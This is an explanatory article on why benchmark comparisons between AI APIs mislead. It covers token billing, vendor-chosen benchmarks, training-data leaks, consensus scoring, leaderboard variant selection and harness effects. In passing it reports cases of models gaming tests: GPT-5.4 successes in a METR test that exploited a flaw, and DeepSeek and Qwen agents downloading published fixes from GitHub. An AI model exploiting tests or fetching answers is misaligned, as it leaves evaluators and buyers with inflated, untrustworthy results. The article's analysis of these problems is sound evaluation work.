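# Why benchmark comparisons between rival AI APIs are hard to trust

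## What is compared when one AI API is said to beat another

An AI API (application programming interface) is a paid service that lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model and receive replies. Companies build customer-service bots, coding tools and document search with these services. Switching between services is fairly easy because nearly all of them accept requests in a format introduced by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

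Sellers of AI APIs compete mainly on benchmark scores and price per token. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model got right, and a token is the unit of text by which sellers bill. A hypothetical comparison might read, "model A matches model B's accuracy at a third of the price." That sentence combines at least five separate claims, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right. To separate them, readers need to know roughly how sellers bill for a request and how a benchmark scores a model.

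### From a request to a bill

A request contains the customer's text, the name of a model and some settings. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in these input tokens and generates output tokens, which the service turns back into text and returns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates on its *Pricing* page that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.

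The customer pays for both, at different rates:

bill = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Sellers publish list prices in dollars per million tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens cost $0.20 plus $0.30, or $0.50. Prices vary widely even within one company. Claude Haiku 5.5 started at $0.10 per million input tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8, eighty times as much.

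Then come the discounts and surcharges. If 40,000 of those 50,000 input tokens repeat text that Anthropic's servers have recently processed and kept, the same session costs about 35 cents. Anthropic takes half off for work that can wait, and doubles the price of Opus 5.5 for customers who want faster replies. Tokenizers add a further wrinkle: they differ between models, so the same page can come to more tokens on one model than on another, and each list price generally refers to the model's own tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* deals with this, for measurements of speed, by converting everything into one standard token. (Artificial Analysis is an independent company that benchmarks AI models and APIs.)

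Much of the bill can also be for text the customer never sees. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the tokens they use to do this, called thinking tokens, count as output. OpenAI says a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem, and does not show them to the customer. Anthropic shows at most a summary but charges for the full original, and its *Thinking* guide warns that the billed token count therefore does not match the visible one. A request that hits its length limit while the model is still thinking can cost money and return no answer.

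An effort setting lets customers influence how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though some models don't accept every level and the default varies by model. Higher effort generally produces better answers and uses more tokens, while the list price per token stays the same.

### Makers and hosts

The company that trained a model is its maker. A company that runs the model and sells access to it is a host. A vendor is any company that sells API access, whether maker or host.

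OpenAI and Anthropic both make and host their models, but other companies host them too. Amazon sells OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI, and bills for them itself, at rates that may differ from OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* page. Amazon and Google also set their own prices for the Claude models they run. Open-weight models can have even more hosts, because their makers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and any company with enough hardware can run them.

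An endpoint is a model as a particular host serves it, with that host's limits and settings. Headlines usually name models, but customers buy access to endpoints. Two endpoints for the same model can behave differently because hosts may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, cap the length of replies or choose different default settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes a measure of these differences.

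### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark combines test data with a metric, a rule for turning a model's outputs into a number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critical studies, uses roughly this definition. The test data is a set of tasks, such as the 198 difficult science questions in the popular benchmark GPQA-Diamond, each with four possible answers.

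The tester needs software, called a harness, to put those questions to a model. The harness for GPQA-Diamond is simple. It adds instructions on how to answer to each question, sends the resulting prompt to an endpoint, searches the reply for a letter from A to D and checks that letter against the answer key.

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The harness supplies the tools and controls what the model sees at each step. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, this means that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

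Besides effort, the tester has to choose other settings, including a maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature to 0 for models that do not reason and 0.6 for those that do, unless the maker recommends something else. Reasoning models may write as many tokens as their makers allow, and the harness resends a failed request up to 30 times.

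These are sensible choices, but another tester could defend different ones. Even whether rival models should get identical prompts and settings has no single right answer. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends judging all outputs by the same criteria. The network, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, says that whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the goal. Identical conditions suit some questions, but a tester who wants to know what a model is capable of may have to find the prompt that suits that model.

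Grading depends on the kind of task. A simple text search will do for multiple choice. For programming tasks the harness runs the model's code against a set of software tests, and for open-ended answers a second AI model often acts as the grader, with a reference answer or a list of criteria to go by. Because a model can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next, testers often run each task several times. If there are k attempts in all, and pᵢ is 1 when attempt i is correct and 0 when it is not, then

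score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks for a model to complete at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, making 198 attempts, so 99 successes would give a score of 50%. The company then combines the results of nine task sets into a single Intelligence Index, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. Some of these results don't start as percentages, including a rating based partly on head-to-head comparisons between different models' work.

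### Where the comparisons appear

Many comparisons start in a launch post, the article in which a maker presents a new model, often with a table of its scores next to those of its rivals. These scores are vendor-reported, meaning that the company that measured and published them also sells the model. Makers have enough at stake commercially to spend heavily on a good result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

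An independent score comes from someone who does not sell the model. Artificial Analysis publishes such scores, as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI found that vendors' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. This suggests that vendors do not simply make up their scores, but it covers only one fairly simple test and does not show how vendors chose which tests to report.

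Some public leaderboards rank models by test scores, and others by votes from people who compare two models' outputs and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis runs both kinds, and its *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) reports millions of votes.

Journalists, bloggers and buyers use the numbers from these places, often in a form close to the invented announcement. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. He included Luna's effort setting, "max", which many retellings would leave out.

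Different kinds of people read these comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *FAQ* names developers, researchers and businesses choosing an AI technology. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators also have an interest, since the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Few of these readers are likely to rerun a test before acting on its result.

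### The announcement, claim by claim

Suppose model A is said to match model B's accuracy at a third of the price. In this invented example, A answered 156 of 200 test questions correctly (78%) and B answered 160 (80%). A's list price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and B's is $6 and $30.

A customer who orders "model A" may not get what was tested, even though the names "model A" and "model B" imply that two identifiable products produced the benchmark answers at known settings. A may have been tested at maximum effort on its maker's own servers, while the customer gets default effort from another host, or even a fallback, which is an answer from a different model when the requested one declines.

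The figure establishes only that A's answers matched the answer key on 156 of these 200 questions. Calling it "accuracy" adds a claim about what the test measured. That claim can be wrong, because a model may do well on exam questions, especially if they leaked into its training data, and still process the buyer's invoices badly.

To say that one model "matches" another is to claim that the gap between their scores could be due to chance. The gap here is only four questions, but an apparent tie on a small test can hide a real difference. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, a 95% confidence interval (a range of values consistent with the measurement, given chance variation) runs from A being 10 points worse to 6 points better.

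The "third of the price" claim is correct for list prices, which are $10 against $30 and $2 against $6. But the saving on output disappears if A needs 12,000 output tokens to answer a question that B answers in 4,000, because both answers then cost 12 cents. Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task alongside token prices, and that figure rises when a model writes longer answers or generates more reasoning.

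The fifth claim, which the announcement only implies, is that whoever ran the tests treated both models alike. But A's vendor may have tested A with a harness tuned to it and copied B's score from B's launch post. Even without faking any answers, a company that sells one of the models can tilt the result by choosing which tests, settings and attempts to publish.

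## Scores that vendors report about their own models

A company preparing a launch post chooses the tests, the settings, the number of attempts and the version of its model to test. It also chooses whether to test its rivals' models itself or copy the scores they published. It can usually defend each choice, but it makes them while hoping that its own model comes out ahead.

### Which benchmarks to show

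Suppose a tester runs two equally good models on twenty benchmarks. Each model will win about ten by chance, so each vendor could publish a table showing only the benchmarks its own model won.

Outsiders can count the results that model makers publish, but they don't know how many go unpublished. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark in the 2025 announcements of 139 models from eleven makers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 benchmarks.

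Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one maker's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from a US mathematics competition for school students, and it appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. A buyer comparing two launch posts may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

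Some makers release far more models than others, so Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks with a formula that rewards breadth:

popularity = √(number of makers × number of releases)

A benchmark that appears in 16 releases scores 4 if they all come from one maker and 8 if they come from four. AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench scored highest.

Two makers may present the same benchmark as a test of different things. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

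Vendors also write their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues counted 36 that a vendor had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI alone used ten of its own. More than half of the 36 came out in 2025. A vendor can also pay for a benchmark that someone else builds, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

All this fits cherry-picking, but also more innocent explanations. New benchmarks come out constantly, and 28.1% of those in the collection dated from 2025 itself. The collection covers image, audio and video models as well as text models, which wouldn't be expected to share many tests. The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, so an obscure test that appeared once counts as much as AIME. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so a score missing from an announcement may have been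 public elsewhere. Their numbers are better evidence that launch posts are hard to compare than that any particular maker hid a bad result.

### Filling in the rivals' columns

In July 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formed when xAI and SpaceX merged, released Grok 4.5. It trained the model with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that, according to Axios' *Scoop*, it had recently acquired. Both companies published announcements.

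According to a footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor compared rival models using their makers' self-reported scores on two coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, but ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself on a third, SWE-Bench Multilingual.

Neither copying a rival's published score nor rerunning the rival's model is clearly fairer. The rival chose the test conditions for its published score, so they may well favor its model, and they differ from the conditions the vendor used for its own. Rerunning the rival's model can put both models under the same conditions, but a vendor has little reason to spend days finding the best settings for a competitor's model.

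Vendors can test their models on the same benchmark under quite different conditions. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published scores on one coding benchmark, includes notes on how companies obtained them. Google reported 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, using a harness called mini-swe-agent. Moonshot, a Chinese company, reported 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average of five trials in a harness it did not name. A table of these three scores would rank models that differ by less than four points and ran under three sets of conditions.

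### The two DeepSWE scores of Grok 4.5

The best-known argument about Grok 4.5 involved DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks from a company called Datacurve. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) included two sets of results. Grok 4.5 scored 62% on version 1.0 of the benchmark, with each model working in its own maker's coding tool, and 53% on version 1.1, with Datacurve running every model in mini-swe-agent.

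| Model | Version 1.0, makers' own tools (SpaceXAI's chart) | Version 1.0, makers' own tools (Artificial Analysis) | Version 1.1, mini-swe-agent (Datacurve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | – | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 56% | 59% |

Grok 4.5 is six points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the first column and six behind in the last.

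The 62% was probably an independent score that SpaceXAI chose to show, although some commentators read the gap between it and the 53% as a sign that the vendor's score was inflated. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, called the 62% "provider-run" and the 53% "neutral". But the label on SpaceXAI's chart, "within each model provider's harness", refers to the software around the model and doesn't specify who ran the test. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0* attributes the runs to "AA", presumably Artificial Analysis. That company published its own results for Grok 4.5 on launch day, in *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), including DeepSWE inside Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool. The middle column of the table, from Artificial Analysis' later comparison *Claude CodeとGrok Build*, is close to SpaceXAI's chart.

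The version change explains little of the gap. *DeepSWE v1.1* (Datacurve, 2026) compares ten combinations of model and effort setting on both versions. The tasks were the same, and the main change was that version 1.1 grades the submitted code in a fresh environment. One combination gained nine points, but none lost more than 3.8. The harness is the likelier cause, because Grok 4.5 did better in Grok Build than in mini-swe-agent, while the other three models did slightly worse in their makers' tools.

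Both scores can be correct, but they apply to different purchases. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states that each row in its public results is "an agent variant, not a model". A developer who uses Grok 4.5 inside Grok Build is buying roughly what scored 62%. For a developer who calls the API from other software, the 53% may be the better guide.

SpaceXAI published unfavourable results along with favourable ones, which many vendors would not have done. Retellings tend to leave out the unfavourable ones. Axios reported that Grok 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks, according to a chart accompanying the announcement. In the four coding charts on SpaceXAI's page, Grok 4.5 leads on two and trails on two.

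### When the test gets into the training data

In its other footnote, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its code had accidentally gone into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark. Cursor said it could not tell how large the advantage was, left CursorBench out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

A model that has seen test material in training can recall part of an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can really solve a share p of the tasks, a share c has leaked into its training data, and it gets all the leaked ones right. Then

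measured score = (1 − c) × p + c

With p at 60% and c at 10%, the model scores 64%. Those four extra points are more than the gap between many rivals. Real leaks are less simple, because a model may forget what it saw or may have seen only related material, as with Cursor's code. handyai wrote that the training set had "memorized the answers", which goes further than anything Cursor disclosed.

Outsiders cannot catch this kind of error by repeating the test, because the leaked material helps the model just as much the second time. They need new questions, or a vendor that checks its training data and discloses any leaks. Datacurve used new questions for DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch and their solutions are never added to the public code projects they concern, which makes it less likely that a model has already been trained on them.

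### One answer or sixty-four

The simplest coding and mathematics scores are pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. Averaging several attempts steadies the number without raising it. Other ways of counting do raise it. Under pass@4, a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. For a task that a model solves half the time, with independent attempts, that works out at

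pass@4 = 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ ≈ 94%

Consensus scoring can raise a model's score without any change to the model. For a score called cons@64, the tester asks the same question 64 times and grades only the most common answer. This works well in mathematics, where the right answer is a single number and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model always gets 20 questions right on a 30-question exam. On the other ten, it finds the right answer 40% of the time, and no particular wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Its expected score with one attempt per question, called pass@1, is (20 + 4) / 30, or 80%. Its cons@64 is almost certain to be 100%, because the right answer will nearly always be the most common one.

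xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 led to a public dispute over its benchmark scores. A chart on xAI's blog showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a 30-question test on which o3-mini-high was then OpenAI's best-performing model. Analytics Insight's *Is xAI's Grok 3 Claim Under Fire?* recounts that OpenAI employees objected because the chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score, which is based on 64 sampled answers to each question. The chart compared Grok 3 scores from 64 sampled answers with an o3-mini-high score from single answers.

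Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY. If OpenAI published consensus scores for its own models, xAI could reasonably publish them for Grok 3. But that doesn't answer the complaint about the missing bar, because a fair chart needed to use the same measure for every model, either cons@64 or pass@1.

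An ordinary API request returns one answer, so a customer who wants the accuracy of cons@64 has to pay for 64 sets of output tokens per question and write the software that counts the votes.

Vendors can also pick the best result across harnesses or settings. LLM Reference notes that Alibaba's Qwen team ran models on DeepSWE in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported the higher score, as the team stated in a footnote. The results table in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, from later in 2026, gives Grok 4.7's scores at extra-high effort, except for its DeepSWE score of 71%, which is marked as high effort. Cursor doesn't give the extra-high score for DeepSWE, so readers can't tell whether it was lower or never measured.

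### The best of 27 variants

A vendor can tilt even a score that somebody else measures, if it can submit many models and choose which one to reveal. Most of the evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between two unnamed models. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

chance that a voter prefers A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

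A lead of 20 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on an AI leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they didn't find the model that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats one explanation from TechCrunch, that the ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

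*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, found that a handful of companies could test several private variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Say that 27 variants each have a true rating of 1,300 and each collects 2,000 votes. With that many votes, luck typically moves a rating by about 8 points in either direction (one standard error). Some variants will land at 1,290 and some at 1,310, and the vendor publishes the highest. For N equally good variants, the expected result is

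expected best rating = true rating + c × standard error

where c depends on N. It is 0 for one variant, about 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The vendor can therefore expect to publish a rating of about 1,316. A competitor that submits a single model of the same quality can expect 1,300.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants before release, and to mark the models it has retired. It also maintained that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

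LMArena is partly right on this last point. Votes cast after a variant is chosen aren't biased in its favour. If it collects another 18,000 votes, the original 2,000 are a tenth of the total, and the expected inflation falls from 16 points to under 2. But LMArena had been announcing models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Launch posts and headlines quote the early rating, when the bias is largest.

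Collecting fresh votes also doesn't remove real differences between a vendor's variants. Variants usually do differ, and testing is a good way to find the one people like best, provided that the vendor then sells that one. Singh and colleagues pointed out that Chatbot Arena did not require this, so the version on the leaderboard might not match the one available through the public API. With Maverick, the votes may have measured the chatty variant quite accurately, but that was not the model developers could use.

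Singh and colleagues also had a stake. According to a passage Willison quotes from their paper, some of them had submitted their own models to Chatbot Arena, and that experience led them to begin the study. Willison called the paper "quite a salty paper". Their stake is a reason to read its tone with care, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, and LMArena's reply confirmed that it allowed testing of multiple variants before release.

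### How often reported scores hold up

Disputes are a poor guide to how often vendors' numbers are wrong, since nobody starts a quarrel over a score that checks out. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA-Diamond scores is more systematic. For each of eight companies, Epoch AI took the best-performing model that it had tested itself and compared its own result with the published one. It then computed

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

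A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as a significant difference at the usual 5% level. None came close.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
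| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

This is good evidence against gross exaggeration. Epoch AI also looked for signs that makers had used majority voting to raise their scores, as in the Grok 3 chart, and found none. The table includes Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard rank caused controversy, and its reported GPQA-Diamond score roughly matched Epoch AI's result.

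The test would miss smaller exaggerations, though. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a maker could overstate its score by 4 to 6 points before the method flagged it, and the published scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 differ by less than two points. The method may also be more lenient than it looks. Errors of that size are about what you would expect from the luck of which 198 questions are in the set, but the makers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that luck should cancel out. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, but that could easily be chance.

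Epoch AI also notes that it checked only one model per company on one benchmark, and that its check would not reveal systematic bias in its own testing. Nor would the check reveal leaked questions, since they would raise both the company's score and Epoch AI's.

GPQA-Diamond is also easy to repeat, but tests of agents are harder. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to reproduce OpenAI's scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 using Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It got 54.7% against OpenAI's 57.7%, 50.7% against 54.4%, and 52.1% against 52.4%. Differences in hardware or set-up could explain the lower scores, which are still close to OpenAI's.

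### What a vendor's score is good for

On this evidence, a buyer can usually trust that some version of the model scored about what the vendor reported, under conditions the vendor chose. An outsider who recreates those conditions will probably get a score within a few points. A score of 62% on a set of hard programming tasks therefore shows that the model can solve such tasks, at least in the harness used for the test. It is much weaker evidence that the model is better than a rival a few points behind, or that it will do as well through an ordinary API request.

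Vendor-reported scores are most believable when they go against the vendor's interest. Cursor wrote CursorBench and helped train Grok 4.7. When new versions of the benchmark came out, Cursor published a table that put Grok 4.7 at 46.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Because this result was unfavorable to a model it had helped train, Cursor had good reason to check it before publishing.

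## How prompts, harnesses and settings change a score

Two testers with no commercial interest in the result can run the same model on the same benchmark and still get different scores. The gap is usually a few points on short exam questions, but it can be more than ten on agent tasks.

### Prompt wording and temperature

GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, is about as simple as benchmarks get, but Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running it use different prompts. One prompt tells the model to think step by step, and another asks only for the letter of the answer. The programs' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

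Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is not a statistically significant difference on so few questions. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the setup the same. Neither prompt nor temperature seems to matter much for a modern reasoning model on a simple test. Prompt wording mattered more for older models, and it can still matter for agents.

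### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

Some harnesses don't search a reply for a letter, or ask for a reply at all. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can calculate how likely each option is as a continuation of the question and pick the likeliest:

option score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Dividing by n keeps long options from scoring lower just because they are long.

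Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 questions under 26 setups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup. Of the three factors, the method of reading the answer had the largest effect.

Parupudi's conclusion that choosing a harness means choosing a winner is a bit strong. Four models came first under at least one setup, but two of them won 24 of the 26 setups. The other two won once each, by one question and by three. Scores based on option probabilities are also a poor guide to what API customers would get, because customers normally receive the text a model writes.

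### Effort settings and output limits

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis's index scores by effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 62.5 at high effort, 64.8 at extra-high and 65.7 at max, while Claude Opus 5 scored 61.5, 62.5 and 63.1. Fable 5.1 scores higher at every matching level, but a table with Fable 5.1 at high effort and Opus 5 at max would put Opus 5 ahead. Testers can't always control the effort level, because some agent tools fix it or change it during a run, as Epoch AI notes.

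A limit on the length of each reply can also lower a model's score, depending on how the harness handles replies that reach it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 27B in three harnesses on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source harness, did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit and 33 of them failed. The model scored 8 to 9 points lower there than in the other two harnesses.

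Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had reached it. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. That fits the explanation, but a gain of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

The total token budget can matter more on long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that score was not the model's limit.

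### Whether the model gets its own reasoning back

An agent sends the model a new request at each step, with a record of the work so far. If the record leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to work out its plan again from the rest of the record.

The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with and without the model's earlier reasoning. On Tau², a successor to the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, M2 scored 87 with it and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the scores were 44.0 and 31.4. On SWE-bench Verified they were closer, at 69.4 and 67.2.

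MiniMax blames OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many services accept but which has no standard way to send reasoning back. A tester could therefore get 64 on Tau² by using the most common way of calling a model. MiniMax was promoting its own API in the same post, so it had a reason to look for a large gap. OpenAI reports a much smaller effect for its own models, a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format.

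### The computer the agent works on

Testers usually run an agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the containers with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). That is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards.

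ZenML, a software company that summarised the study, says Anthropic's system treated the resources listed for each task as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit. A program can crash if it briefly needs more memory than the listed amount, even if the model's solution is right.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set its own limits. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for a reasonable setting that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. A change in the first digit of the version number now means that testers have to run the models again, while a change in the second means they only have to regrade the old answers.

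Internet access can make a much bigger difference than memory. Liu and Han's early runs allowed it, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, blocks GitHub in its SWE-Bench Pro tests and hides the project's history, where an agent might otherwise find the answer.

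### Grading

A person might reject code that passes a benchmark's tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed.

Rules on partial credit also affect scores. In its version of AutomationBench, a test of office work across several apps, Artificial Analysis scores each task by the share of objectives completed, but gives zero if the agent breaks a "guardrail" by interfering with something it was supposed to leave alone. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives and breaks one guardrail gets 0%, while counting only objectives would give it 90%.

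A score also depends on whether graders count successes achieved by cheating. OpenAI's playbook describes a METR test that estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle, measured by the time the task takes a human. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

An AI model used as a grader may favour work by models from its own family. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this bias in its AA-Briefcase benchmark by using panels of three graders, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one member of the panel decides each pass-or-fail check, but it decides that check for every model.

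### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI calls the harness (its term is "scaffold") the most important choice in setting up an agent test. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

Harnesses may affect scores less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the scores range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread comes from combining two models.

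Some of the score differences people attribute to harnesses are due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they looked at. Most harness comparisons run each harness only once.

Liu and Han's study is useful because they did repeat their runs. Switching harness typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the result on 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

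There were exceptions besides the output-limit problem. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. So good harnesses often score about the same, but their scores can differ when a quirk of the model interacts with a quirk of the software, which is hard to predict.

### A ranking that reverses

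*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. All the harnesses requested high effort, and the requests went to each model's own maker. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT by 8 |
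| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT by 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 19 |
| Maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 | GPT by 4 |

A tester who used only OpenHands would report that Claude was 8 percentage points better than GPT, while one who used only PI would report that GPT was 30 points better. Picking the best harness for each model would give scores of 36 against 38, close to a tie.

PI is a minimal harness with four tools and no time limit on commands, so an agent can wait on a hung command until the whole task times out. This happened in 34 PI runs across two benchmarks and all the models tested. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands. PI also ends the run when a reply hits the output limit, while OpenHands lets the model continue. Li and colleagues had raised OpenHands' output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, which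 may also have helped. They examined only a few matched runs closely, so it isn't clear how much of Claude's drop each difference explains.

They also counted only one run per task. The uncertainty in the gap between two models is roughly

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

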